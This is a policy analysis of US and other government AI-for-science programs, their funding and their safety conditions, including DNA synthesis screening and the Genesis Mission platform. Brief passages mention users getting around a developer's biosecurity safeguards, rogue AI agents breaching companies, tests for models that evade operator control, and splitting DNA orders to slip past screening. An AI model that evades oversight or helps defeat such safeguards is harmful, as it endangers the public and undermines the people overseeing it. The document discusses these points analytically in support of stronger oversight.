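# Government AI-for-science programs: what they fund and what safety conditions they set

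## The argument that faster science justifies public investment in AI

AI for science is the use of artificial intelligence to do or speed up scientific research, from predicting protein shapes to planning experiments. Since 2025 the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and China have each adopted public programs for it. The programs differ considerably in size and design, but the governments all justify the spending with the acceleration rationale, the argument that AI will speed up scientific discovery and that faster discovery is worth paying for.

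The argument that faster science justifies public investment in AI matters beyond science policy because the same money, computers and data can also help to build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a few companies develop. What support the argument justifies, and what governments ask for in return, therefore matter for AI safety too.

### The argument in five premises

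Officials rarely set the argument out in steps. Put in order, it runs roughly like this:

1. Scientific discovery drives health and prosperity.
2. Research is getting harder, or at least slower for the same money.
3. AI can raise research productivity, meaning the results that a unit of research effort yields.
4. Governments hold inputs that companies lack: scientific data, laboratories, supercomputers and research grants.
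5. A country that waits will fall behind.

Few people dispute that science contributes to prosperity. *Artificial Intelligence in Science*, a 2023 report from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, goes further and argues that making research more productive could be the most valuable use of AI. *Accelerating science could be the most valuable use of AI*, an OECD blog post about the report, argues that research feeds innovation, which raises productivity and so living standards, and that this matters more as the working-age share of the population shrinks. The post adds that, according to economic theory, growth from more productive research lasts longer than growth from automating production. It also lists gaps in knowledge that lead to deaths. For example, the most recent class of antibiotics dates from 1987.

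Whether research is getting harder is less settled, and the OECD publication makes the claim only conditionally. It cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who argued in 2020 that it takes ever more researchers to keep up a given rate of progress. If they are right, governments must keep spending more just to hold discovery at its present pace. But that isn't a reason to fund AI in particular, since larger grants or better-run institutions could also address the problem.

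The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that AI raises research productivity. The US Department of Energy wants its program to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, as McKenzie (2025) reported for the American Institute of Physics. Supporters can point to demonstrations such as one in the UK government's *AI for Science Strategy* (2025), in which a mobile robot chemist in Liverpool ran 688 experiments in eight days and found a new catalyst without human intervention. However, speeding up one stage of research does not guarantee faster science. The economists Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, note that research and development has many bottlenecks, so the remaining slow steps may hold back the whole process even when AI fully automates others.

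The argument so far could equally justify investment by companies. The premise about public inputs gives the state a reason to invest. In the order that launched the American program, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), President Trump described federal scientific datasets as the world's largest such collection and told the Energy Secretary to bring them together with the national laboratories' supercomputers. The OECD writers make a similar point about universities, which usually cannot afford commercial cloud computing on the scale that state-of-the-art AI needs. But companies also hold inputs that governments lack. AI companies own the most capable models, and drug companies keep a great deal of unpublished data. The premise therefore probably supports something closer to an exchange than a one-sided gift, so the terms matter.

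The fear of falling behind fits poorly with the rest of the argument. Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, told a Senate committee that the country leading in AI for science would lead in discovery, with "a head start in the translation of discoveries to products". Yet scientific knowledge spreads through published papers, which latecomers can read, and one country's use of it leaves no less for the others. The premise fits companies, products and military advantage better than it fits cures or knowledge. It is also the premise most likely to weaken safety requirements, since a government that believes it is in a race has a reason to avoid anything that slows it down.

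### AlphaFold and the Protein Data Bank

The standard example of AI speeding up science is AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind built to predict the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional structure, and the structure helps explain what the protein does and which drugs might bind to it. Reading the sequence of amino acids is cheap, but according to Hill and Stein, working out the shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. Experimenters have solved the structures of fewer than 0.1% of the hundreds of millions of proteins whose sequences are known.

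Since 1994 researchers have measured progress with a blind test every two years, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). Teams receive protein sequences whose structures experimenters have solved but not yet released, and assessors score the predictions out of 100. Through 2016 the winners rarely averaged more than 40. DeepMind's first AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold2 reached nearly 90 in 2020, about the level assessors had long treated as equal to an experiment. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) reported in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that AlphaFold2's typical error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

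DeepMind put 365,000 predicted protein structures online for free in July 2021 and more than 200 million a year later. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. This may be the best example for the argument that faster science justifies public investment in AI, because the problem was 50 years old, the test was blind, and there was little doubt about which human task the machine could do.

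DeepMind, however, trained AlphaFold on the Protein Data Bank, an open archive of structures that other scientists had worked out by experiment. The archive began in 1971 with seven structures and has received US government funding ever since, according to Rutgers' *As the Protein Data Bank Thrives, Its Funding Is Renewed*. Public funders in Europe and Japan help pay for its branches there. The archive now holds more than 230,000 structures. Berman and Burley, in *Protein Data Bank (PDB)*, estimate that replacing them would cost nearly $23 billion, while the core operations of the archive's American center ran on about $10 million of federal funding in 2024.

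The computing was modest by comparison. Jumper and colleagues trained the model on structures from the archive, supplemented with the system's own predictions for about 350,000 sequences from a public database. A training run took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's AI chips, a tiny amount of computing by the standards of frontier AI.

This history is the best support for the premise about public inputs, because decades of public spending produced the data that a company with unusual skill used to build AlphaFold. It also suggests that the success will be hard to repeat. The UK government calls AlphaFold "a singular achievement" and says materials science, fluid dynamics and neuroscience have no equivalent because they lack a Protein Data Bank. And public spending on data does not guarantee that the results will be public. Recent AlphaFold releases have come without the training data and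 source code that the rival project OpenFold publishes, according to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*.

AlphaFold's effect on the rest of biology has so far been narrower than its fame suggests. Hill and Stein found that scientists kept solving structures by experiment at almost the same rate, often using AlphaFold's predictions as a starting point. Basic research increased on proteins that previously had no known structure, but early-stage drug discovery on those proteins did not, at least through 2024. The drug discovery result is noisy.

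### Scientific tools and frontier AI

AlphaFold is a specialized scientific tool that predicts protein structures, whereas a frontier model can review papers, debug programs and do many other tasks. A public program can advance either kind of AI, and people who promise that AI will cure cancer often switch between the two without saying so. As governments usually make it, the argument that faster science justifies public investment is much stronger for specialized tools than for frontier AI.

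The best evidence that AI speeds up science comes from AlphaFold, a specialized tool applied to a problem that happened to suit it. A writer for Transformer, a publication about AI, attributes its success to a large set of clean data, a known form of answer and an existing way to check it. Most of medicine lacks these conditions. "There is no Cancer Data Bank," the writer notes, and much of the missing data has to come from living bodies as they age. The physician-scientist Emilia Javorsky argues in the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer* that biology's complexity, poor data and bad incentives hold back cures more than a shortage of intelligence does. Dave Ricks, who runs the drug company Eli Lilly, said in an interview that predicting a protein's structure represents perhaps a thousandth of the kinds of problems in drug discovery. According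 to Fortune (2026), he wants more narrow models, each trained on specialized data.

The public inputs also suit specialized tools better. A university group that wants to predict the properties of new alloys may be unable to get the measurements or computing time unless a public body provides them. Frontier AI companies already raise very large sums privately, so while they may still want government data and laboratories, it is less obvious that they need public help to exist.

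Ricks's own figure helps to make a serious case for frontier AI as a scientific instrument. If structure prediction is one problem in a thousand, building a data bank for each of the others would take generations. A general system that can read the literature, propose a hypothesis and plan the experiment might make headway where no such dataset exists. The limits Javorsky describes also bind hardest where somebody has to grow cells or wait for patients. They matter much less in mathematics or software, where a computer can often check an answer at once. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, in *AI in Science*, expect this sort of unevenness, with returns that vary by field and by stage of research. However, the case for frontier AI needs evidence that AlphaFold's record cannot supply. Dario Amodei, the head of the frontier AI company Anthropic, has conceded that "we haven't yet delivered on our big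 promises to benefit the world".

In practice the line is blurry. Several programs pay for scientific foundation models, which are large models that learn from scientific data and can be adapted to many tasks within a field. Some also pay for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own and often run on a frontier model. A useful test is whether public support goes toward using a frontier model or developing the next one. Paying for chemists' access to an existing model mostly supports use, while giving the model's developer a new dataset or supercomputer time for training supports development, even if no money changes hands.

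### Three kinds of condition and four questions

Specialized tools can be dangerous too. The OECD paper mentions AI's growing ability to design harmful molecules semi-autonomously as an unsolved problem for research governance. Governments can attach conditions to their support for any kind of AI, but official documents often use words such as "secure" or "responsible" for very different conditions. It is useful to distinguish three kinds.

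Security controls protect data, models or computers from theft or misuse by outsiders. The Genesis Mission order, for example, requires outside collaborators to go through vetting and comply with cybersecurity standards and export controls.

Rules on scientists' conduct cover research integrity, such as honest reporting and checking AI output for fabrications, and biosecurity, such as a review before anyone alters a dangerous virus. LawAI, a legal research group, has used the Genesis order to call for updated oversight of dual-use research, which could serve harmful ends as well as good ones.

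Requirements on the AI model itself concern what the model can do and how it behaves. Before a model is used, a funder might require tests of whether it gives real help to someone making a weapon or evades its operators' control. The funder might stop the funding if the results are bad enough.

A project can fully meet one kind of condition without meeting the others. A vetted team on a secure supercomputer can still train a model that nobody has tested for dangerous abilities. A biosecurity review of one experiment provides little information about what the same model would do for its next user. Public support depends on the safety of the AI only if there are requirements on the model itself.

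Wording alone does not show whether a condition has any force. Four questions help, and they apply to every program:

- Who must comply?
- What must they show?
- Who checks?
- What do they lose if they fail?

The Protein Data Bank's deposit requirement illustrates a condition with an answer to each of the four questions. Depositing structures was voluntary at first, but by the 1980s it was clear that the field risked losing valuable data. Scientists petitioned for a rule, and most journals came to require a deposit. Berman and Burley describe the current process. Researchers who want to publish a structure must show a valid entry in the archive, with the experimental data behind it. The archive's expert staff check the entry, and editors and reviewers receive a validation report. Researchers who refuse to comply cannot publish the structure. By contrast, the UK government's promise to develop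 its actions "with responsible AI at their core" does not, on its own, answer any of the four questions.

Governments announced the programs within a year. The UK government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025, and the White House released its AI Action Plan in July. China's AI Plus initiative followed in August, and the European Union's strategy for AI in science came out in October. The UK published its AI for Science Strategy on November 20, and Trump signed the Genesis Mission order four days later.

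## The US AI Action Plan of July 2025

The White House published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, on July 23, 2025. The 23-page plan followed a public consultation that drew more than 10,000 comments, according to the R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*. The plan is essentially a list of recommendations to federal agencies. Each topic has a short argument followed by "recommended policy actions", such as a new research program, a rule or a review.

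The plan provides no funding, because only Congress can appropriate money, and it lacks the legal force of an executive order. Whether an action is carried out depends on the agency, its budget and any later orders, such as the one that cites the plan and launched the Genesis Mission. In January 2026 the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026) called Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), to a hearing on how agencies were carrying out the plan and what obstacles they might face.

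The White House web page for *America's AI Action Plan* begins, "America is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence." In a quotation at the front of the plan, reproduced on Chiang's website, President Trump starts with "a new frontier of scientific discovery" and goes on to call unchallenged technological dominance a national security imperative. The argument for public investment starts from the premise about falling behind, and the benefits of science follow from it. Science and scientific data take up two of the fifteen headings under the first of the plan's three pillars, innovation. The other two pillars cover infrastructure and international diplomacy.

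### Actions on science and data

The White House supports its case for AI-enabled science by pointing to models that already generate protein structures and new materials, and to general-purpose models that show promise in forming hypotheses and designing experiments (full text reproduced in AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). It acknowledges that predictions are of little use unless scientists can also run more experiments. Hill and Stein describe this same bottleneck, and the plan's first action responds directly to it.

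The two headings contain nine actions:

| Action | Responsible agency |
|---|---|
| Invest in automated laboratories that scientists can use remotely | National Science Foundation (NSF), Department of Energy, National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), other federal partners |
| Support focused research organizations through long-term agreements | None named |
| Consider the impact of researchers' earlier datasets when reviewing their new proposals | None named |
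| Require federally funded researchers to disclose non-proprietary, non-sensitive datasets that AI models use in their research | None named |
| Recommend minimum quality standards for scientific data used to train AI | A subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across agencies |
| Issue overdue rules on access to federal statistical data | Office of Management and Budget |
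| Set up secure computing for work on restricted federal data | NSF, Department of Energy |
| Open an online portal to restricted data | NSF |
| Explore a program to sequence the genomes of life on federal lands | National Science and Technology Council, with five departments and agencies including NSF |

The laboratories in the first row would serve engineering, materials science, chemistry, biology and neuroscience. Companies, agencies or research institutions could build them, in coordination with the Energy Department's national laboratories. Hujber, writing for the innovation policy group SSTI, quotes a definition of such "cloud labs" as automated physical laboratories that scientists program and control remotely. In an autonomous laboratory, AI chooses the experiments and uses the results to guide its next choice. A cloud lab need not work this way, but it uses much the same equipment,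 and an AI agent can send instructions to a software-controlled laboratory as easily as a person can.

Focused research organizations, a newer kind of institution, are typically nonprofit teams that work for a fixed number of years on one tool or dataset too large for a university group and not profitable enough for a company. AlphaFold was trained on protein structures from the Protein Data Bank, which suggests why a team that builds such a dataset might be worth funding.

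Of the two actions on releasing data, one would give scientists a better chance of winning their next grant if their earlier datasets proved useful to others. The other would require researchers to release data, but it exempts proprietary data and the plan names no agency to check compliance, so a researcher who works with a company could probably keep the most valuable data private. The quality standards would apply to biological, chemical, physical and materials data. They matter because measurements from different laboratories are often hard to combine, and a model trained on inconsistent data will learn the inconsistencies too.

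The most unusual item is the genome program, which would produce training data for biological foundation models. It would cover land ranging from hot springs in Yellowstone to the Alaskan Arctic. The White House asks agencies only to "explore" the program.

None of the nine actions has a budget or a deadline, so it's hard to tell when an agency has failed to carry one out. The actions also set no safety requirements for the AI that would use the laboratories or the data. The closest provisions cover secure computing and confidentiality, which are security controls.

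Most of this would help specialized scientific tools at least as much as frontier AI. Other parts of the plan are more general. The White House wants technology companies to give researchers more access to computing power, models and data through the National AI Research Resource, a pilot program at NSF. This access would support the use of existing models. The White House also asks for investment in "new and transformative paradigms that advance the capabilities of AI", which would support developing the next generation of models, whether or not scientists use them.

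### Actions on safety

In the plan, the White House acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. The main remedy is a research program led by DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, together with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The program would cover interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control (keeping a system within the limits its operators set) and robustness against inputs designed to make a system fail. The White House would also make these subjects a priority in the next national research plan and bring in academics for a hackathon to look for weaknesses in AI systems.

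CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's NIST, has the largest role in the plan's evaluation work. The White House wants it to test frontier models for national security risks, especially whether they could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It would do this "in partnership with frontier AI developers", but the plan does not require developers to submit models and sets no consequence for a bad result. CAISI would also check foreign models for hidden backdoors and Chinese models for censorship, and hold meetings at least twice a year for agencies and researchers to share testing methods.

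The White House asks for a real condition on research funding only in biosecurity. It wants every institution that receives federal science funding to get synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. It also asks for this requirement to be enforced, instead of relying on "voluntary attestation", and for suppliers to have a way to share data about suspicious customers.

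### How suppliers screen DNA orders

Biologists have been able to order custom DNA for decades. A laboratory submits a sequence online, and a company makes the DNA and ships it. Benchtop synthesizers now let laboratories print DNA themselves. The sequences have become longer, and scientists can assemble them into genes or even the whole genome of a virus or bacterium. The fear is that AI could help someone design or choose a dangerous sequence, and that a supplier would then make it without noticing the danger.

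The current rules date from November 5, 2026, when the White House issued its National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. ("Nucleic acid" covers both DNA and its chemical relative RNA.) Hayley Severance and Jake Jordan of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, describe it in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026), a guide for research institutions, adds some detail. Once the policy is in force, an order will go through roughly these steps:

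1. A researcher places the order with a company on a public list of "Adherent Suppliers". The Department of Health and Human Services maintains the list in coordination with the Department of Agriculture.
2. The supplier verifies the customer's identity and legitimacy.
3. If the sequence has 50 or more nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, the supplier submits it to a screener that NIST has verified.
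4. The screener looks for sequences of concern, meaning stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. NIST maintains the list of these and the algorithm for identifying them.
5. If the screener flags the order, it notifies federal authorities such as the FBI. The supplier also reports any concern that it cannot resolve.
6. The supplier keeps its records for at least eight years.

No company employee can stop an order placed on a benchtop synthesizer, so the machine must block any job that a verified screener has not authorized. NIST can approve conditions for limited offline use.

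### Whether funded institutions must use these suppliers

On paper, recipients of federal research funding must buy synthetic nucleic acids from suppliers that screen orders, but the new requirement takes full effect only in October 2027. Before the Action Plan, the Biden administration's OSTP *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) had already told funding agencies to make recipients buy only from suppliers that followed its screening practices. Its weakness was verification. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, suppliers declared their own compliance and could choose their own screening software. They also checked sequences in stretches of 200 nucleotides, compared with the new threshold of 50. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) criticized the reliance on self-declaration and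 asked for outside assessors to stress-test the screening.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework. The Action Plan repeated the goal two months later. *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2025) noted that the replacement was still unfinished in December, after the Genesis Mission had begun. The policy appeared 15 months after the deadline in Trump's order.

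The four questions from the previous section show how much stronger it is than the framework.

The policy covers recipients of federal life sciences funding and their subrecipients. Companies and private laboratories that take no such funding are exempt. The Action Plan proposed a broader rule for all institutions with federal science funding.

Institutions must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from listed suppliers. Most of the requirements apply to the suppliers, which must use a verified screener, check customers, report flagged orders and keep records.

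NIST writes the standards, verifies the screeners, and tests both screeners and suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them ("red-teaming"). This role is the largest improvement over the 2024 framework, but it is also the most fragile part because NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding".

An institution that doesn't comply can lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Compliance also falls under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government.

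These penalties are severe for a university that depends on federal grants. The policy therefore has a clear answer to all four questions, at least on paper, which is rare for a safety condition on research funding. Drew Endy of Stanford University considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of reporting in *Science*. But he also warned that NIST has much to do in a short time without assured funding.

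Other biosecurity experts in the same account worry about what the screening will miss. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology says that someone could order many fragments shorter than 50 nucleotides from different suppliers and join them together. Data sharing between suppliers, which the Action Plan proposed, might help catch such a customer. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University says that the rules cover only new benchtop machines, so those already in laboratories remain open to misuse. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back old machines but doesn't require it. She adds that people can alter DNA in many ways without synthesizing it from scratch.

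The larger gap is the private market. A supplier with both federally funded and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but one with only private customers has little reason to bear the cost. Someone who wants to build a pathogen would presumably not apply for a federal grant. In June 2026, scientists, technologists and former officials called for mandatory screening (GEN, *Open Letter*). Senators Tom Cotton (Republican) and Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) have introduced a bill that would cover every supplier selling to American customers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the political momentum to shared security concerns, industry support and past incidents. She also suggests that foreign suppliers might adopt American rules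 to keep access to the market. Congress had not passed such a law by mid-November 2026.

### Where the biosecurity rules leave AI models

DNA screening governs how scientists obtain materials and places no requirements on the AI model that may have designed the sequence. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that the duties fall on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on developers of biological design tools or of the models behind them.

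The same is mostly true of a second policy, which the White House issued in July 2026 to stop high-risk life sciences research. The policy can apply if a scientist uses a computer to design a more dangerous virus and then plans to make it. Purely computational work, including building the design software, remains allowed unless it involves a country or other entity of concern.

There is a reasonable case for putting the controls at this point. A dangerous design can't do harm until someone turns it into a physical molecule, and many AI-generated designs will not work. Checking orders also works regardless of which model the customer used. But screeners have to recognize a dangerous sequence to stop it, and NIST has warned that AI could design harmful sequences that current tools fail to detect. The model's own safeguards can fail too. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic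 reported in September 2026 that users had gotten around biosecurity protections in its models. The company described them as working scientists and did not claim that they meant harm.

### CAISI's testing by late 2026

Federal testing of frontier models has developed less openly than the DNA rules. On August 3, 2026, the White House announced that it had finalized a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models, but officials did not release the document, its measures or the date on which companies would start (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The tests concern models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*), and the announcement came weeks after rogue AI agents had breached several companies. The framework was still secret in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House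 framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It is still a small office in the Commerce Department, but its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press story that PBS News ran as *AP sources* (2026) on November 8. ABC News' version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), adds that the center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

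The testing may still be going on, and the center may be privately giving useful warnings to companies and security agencies. But outsiders have little way to judge how many models it tests, how well it tests them, or whether any developer has changed a release because of the results. The answers to the four questions are weak here because no developer has to take part, the standard is secret, and a company that declines to cooperate faces no known penalty.

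### Disagreement over the plan's approach to safety

Critics objected to the plan's priorities from the start. Axios' *White House releases AI action plan* (2025) described it as permission for industry to move as fast as it wants, in contrast to the Biden administration's focus on safety. In Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan*, Raj Korpan saw "a troubling shift away from safe, accountable AI" and accused the administration of gutting NSF while relying on it to carry out the plan.

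Defenders can fairly answer the first charge by pointing to the plan's text, which contains more on interpretability, evaluation and biosecurity than the word "race" suggests. The charge about NSF is harder to answer. The plan has no money of its own, so it depends on the budgets of the agencies it assigns work to. NSF has a part in four of the nine actions on science and data and in the research on interpretability and control, so cuts at the agency would weaken both the science and the safety research.

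Supporters of the plan argue that developing AI quickly improves security. The R Street Institute praised the plan as a "pro-innovation path" to beating China, and the White House argues that AI is too important to "smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". The White House also argues that because American models are the most capable, their risks preview what adversaries will have later. A government that learned of a new danger from its own companies' models would have time to prepare.

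That seems right, but a preview is useful only if someone studies it carefully and reports what they find. The argument for leading therefore depends on well-staffed evaluators with access to the models, which makes the lack of a permanent leader at CAISI a problem even by the plan's own reasoning. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a related criticism, that the country should not accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". Officials have some reason for secrecy, since detailed tests of hacking ability could help attackers or end up in a model's training data. This would justify withholding the test questions, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold the whole framework.

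The White House accepts in principle that public money can depend on how an AI model behaves. The Action Plan recommends that the government contract only with large language model developers whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". It also recommends limiting AI-related funding for states whose AI regulations might make the money less effective. The plan does not recommend making contracts or funding depend on whether a model has dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone build a weapon.

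## The Genesis Mission order and its research platform

On November 24, 2025, four months after the AI Action Plan, President Trump signed the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission*. It directs the Energy Secretary to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, data and equipment into one AI research platform, and to choose national problems for scientists to work on with it. It also sets dates for this work. The order is a firmer commitment than anything in the plan, which could only make recommendations, because an executive order binds the agencies that answer to the president.

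### Purpose, leaders and legal limits

The order's case for AI in science rests on competition and security much more than on health. In the Federal Register text, Trump begins with "a race for global technology dominance" in AI. The benefits he lists are faster discovery, national security, "energy dominance", more productive workers and a better return on public research money. He doesn't mention health, disease or medicine, although biotechnology is one of the fields the program must cover.

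He also promises "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization". So the government intends the program both to help build more capable AI and to use existing AI in laboratories.

Trump calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", which built the atomic bomb. The comparison has some basis, because the Energy Department and its laboratory system grew out of that project. But the Manhattan Project had one goal, a clear test of success and an enormous budget, while the Genesis Mission has dozens of goals and gets no money from the order. *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) quotes Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, comparing the mission to the Apollo moon landings.

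Energy Secretary Chris Wright is responsible for the mission and chose Darío Gil, his under secretary for science and a longtime IBM executive, to direct it. Kratsios provides "general leadership" and brings in other agencies. But the order gives detailed tasks mainly to the Energy Department, so Sokhansanj and Arnold, writing for LawAI, call the coordination between agencies "more aspirational".

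They also stress that an executive order cannot create funding or legal authority, which must come from Congress. Six of the order's provisions are "subject to available appropriations", and a closing clause applies the same limit to everything else. The department therefore had to start with the money and powers it already had. Sokhansanj and Arnold point to a section of the 2025 budget law that gave the department $150 million for "transformational artificial intelligence models". Congress told it in that section to prepare large scientific datasets with private partners and to create "self-improving" AI models, for uses such as chip design and new energy technologies.

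Another closing clause prevents anyone from using the order to sue the government, so if Wright misses a deadline, he answers only to the president and perhaps to Congress.

### The origin of the doubling target

The program's best-known goal, to double research productivity within a decade, comes from a Department of Energy press release issued the same day as the order, *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025). In the order itself, Trump promises to "dramatically accelerate scientific discovery" and "multiply the return" on research spending, but gives no figure or date. Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, describes the doubling as a goal that officials added over the following year, although the press release already included it.

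The wording of the goal has also changed. The release promises to double the "productivity and impact" of American science and engineering, but Gil, quoted further down, refers to doubling "R&D productivity". By January 2026, according to FedScoop's *Energy official says agency will deliver Genesis Mission goals*, the goal was to double the productivity of the country's research and development budget. These are different targets. A laboratory could publish twice as many papers per dollar without having any more impact, and companies do a great deal of research outside the federal budget. None of the three versions includes a baseline or a way to measure progress.

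A target in a press release also creates no duties. Under the order, Wright must report each year on "measurable scientific advances", publications and prototypes, but he doesn't have to say how close the country is to a doubling.

### The platform's six components

The order calls the platform the American Science and Security Platform and lists six things it must provide "to the maximum extent practicable". The examples below come from the Department of Energy's March slides, *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026), and its web page on the national challenges.

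| Component | Example |
|---|---|
| Supercomputers and secure cloud computing, for training and running AI models and for simulation | Aurora at Argonne National Laboratory and Perlmutter at Lawrence Berkeley |
| AI frameworks, including agents that explore designs, evaluate experiments and automate workflows | URSA, a Los Alamos system whose agents plan research, write and run code, and search the literature |
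| Computational tools for prediction, simulation and design | MALA, software from Sandia that predicts the electronic structure of materials |
| Foundation models for particular scientific fields | Models that Fermilab is developing from the data of several particle detectors |
| Secure access to federal, open, proprietary and synthetic data | Eight decades of nuclear research, which the department wants to digitize |
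| Tools for autonomous experiments and manufacturing | An automated system at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory for recovering valuable metals |

Some of these tools are older than the mission. MALA, which Sandia developed with the Center for Advanced Systems Understanding, won an industry award in 2023. The standard way to calculate a material's electronic structure can handle only a few hundred atoms in practice. Researchers have used MALA on more than 100,000 atoms, and it was over 5,000 times faster than the standard method for a system of 2,000 atoms. The Genesis Mission contributes by making MALA available to more people.

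Two groups are building much of the platform. The American Science Cloud connects the computers, data stores and commercial cloud services, and manages logins, permissions and the allocation of computing time. The Transformational AI Models Consortium develops reusable software for the scientific teams. Its teams include one each for model evaluation, "AI Self Improvement" and "Safety and Security".

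The platform also gives scientists access to companies' frontier models through a "Model Access Gateway". Users can choose a model and generate a key without waiting for procurement, according to a demonstration video described in FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026). The platform supports the development of new scientific models as well. Gil told a House committee that some of the models would have open weights, which outsiders can download, while others would be classified.

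The department's recent documents use "Super Intelligence", or SI, where the order uses "artificial intelligence". This seems to be mostly a change of vocabulary, since the department now uses the term even for software that calibrates a quantum sensor.

### How one research question moves through the platform

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes a "closed-loop AI experimentation platform", in which the results of one experiment determine the next. FedScoop's *Energy official emphasizes tempo, accountability in reaching key Genesis Mission goals* reports that Gil described an early version at the House hearing in December 2025. A scientist asks a question, and the software reserves time on a supercomputer, waits for the results and analyzes them. It then starts an experiment and uses the results in the next round.

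Pacific Northwest's work on metals is a useful case. Samarium, a rare earth element, is an ingredient of some powerful magnets, and the United States would like to recover it from old ones. Chemists can dissolve a samarium-cobalt magnet and then adjust the solution until the samarium turns solid and the cobalt stays dissolved. The hard part is finding the right conditions. On a complete version of the platform, the search might go like this:

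1. **Data.** A chemist logs in and gathers earlier measurements of how samarium and cobalt behave in different solutions.
2. **Model.** A model trained on these measurements predicts which acidity, temperature and added chemicals would separate the metals best.
3. **Agent.** An AI agent picks the most promising combinations, checks some of them in a simulation and writes instructions for the laboratory.
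4. **Robotic laboratory.** Machines mix the solutions and measure what settles out.
5. **Result.** The agent compares the purity and yield with the model's predictions and decides what to try next.
6. **New data.** Every result, including the failures, goes back into the dataset and improves the model for the next round.

The laboratory already has a narrower version of this, a system that plans separations, learns from the experiments and tries again. According to the Department of Energy, it has recovered samarium from magnets, other rare earths from neodymium magnets, and magnesium from the wastewater of oil and gas wells. The department says the approach can cut the search from months or years to days. But it describes the yields only as "high" and gives no comparison with chemists working without AI, so it is hard to judge how much the system helped.

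The last step would make the platform more than a collection of tools. Brian Spears, the mission's technical director, describes "closed, self-reinforcing loops" in GovCIO's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research*. Scientists rarely publish failed experiments, so a shared record of them could be valuable in much the way the Protein Data Bank was. Some loops will still be slow, because engineers may need years to learn whether a new alloy survives inside a reactor.

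### The national challenges

The order required at least 20 "science and technology challenges of national importance" across advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear fission and fusion, quantum information science, and semiconductors. The Department of Energy published *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* on February 12, 2026.

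Some of the 26 challenges are close to practical use. In one, the department wants AI to make decisions about the power grid 20 to 100 times faster and to improve the cost and reliability of electricity by up to 10%. Another would cut the time needed to develop new materials from decades to months. Others are basic science, such as "Unifying Physics from Quarks to the Cosmos", or serve the military. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, runs the security challenges separately. The department has suggested using AI agents, among other techniques, to help optimize design and manufacturing for nuclear deterrence.

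*White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission* (Smith, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the White House added challenges from more than 15 agencies to the list. By November there were 33 challenges and 20 participating agencies. The subjects now include health, which Trump left out of the order, and space.

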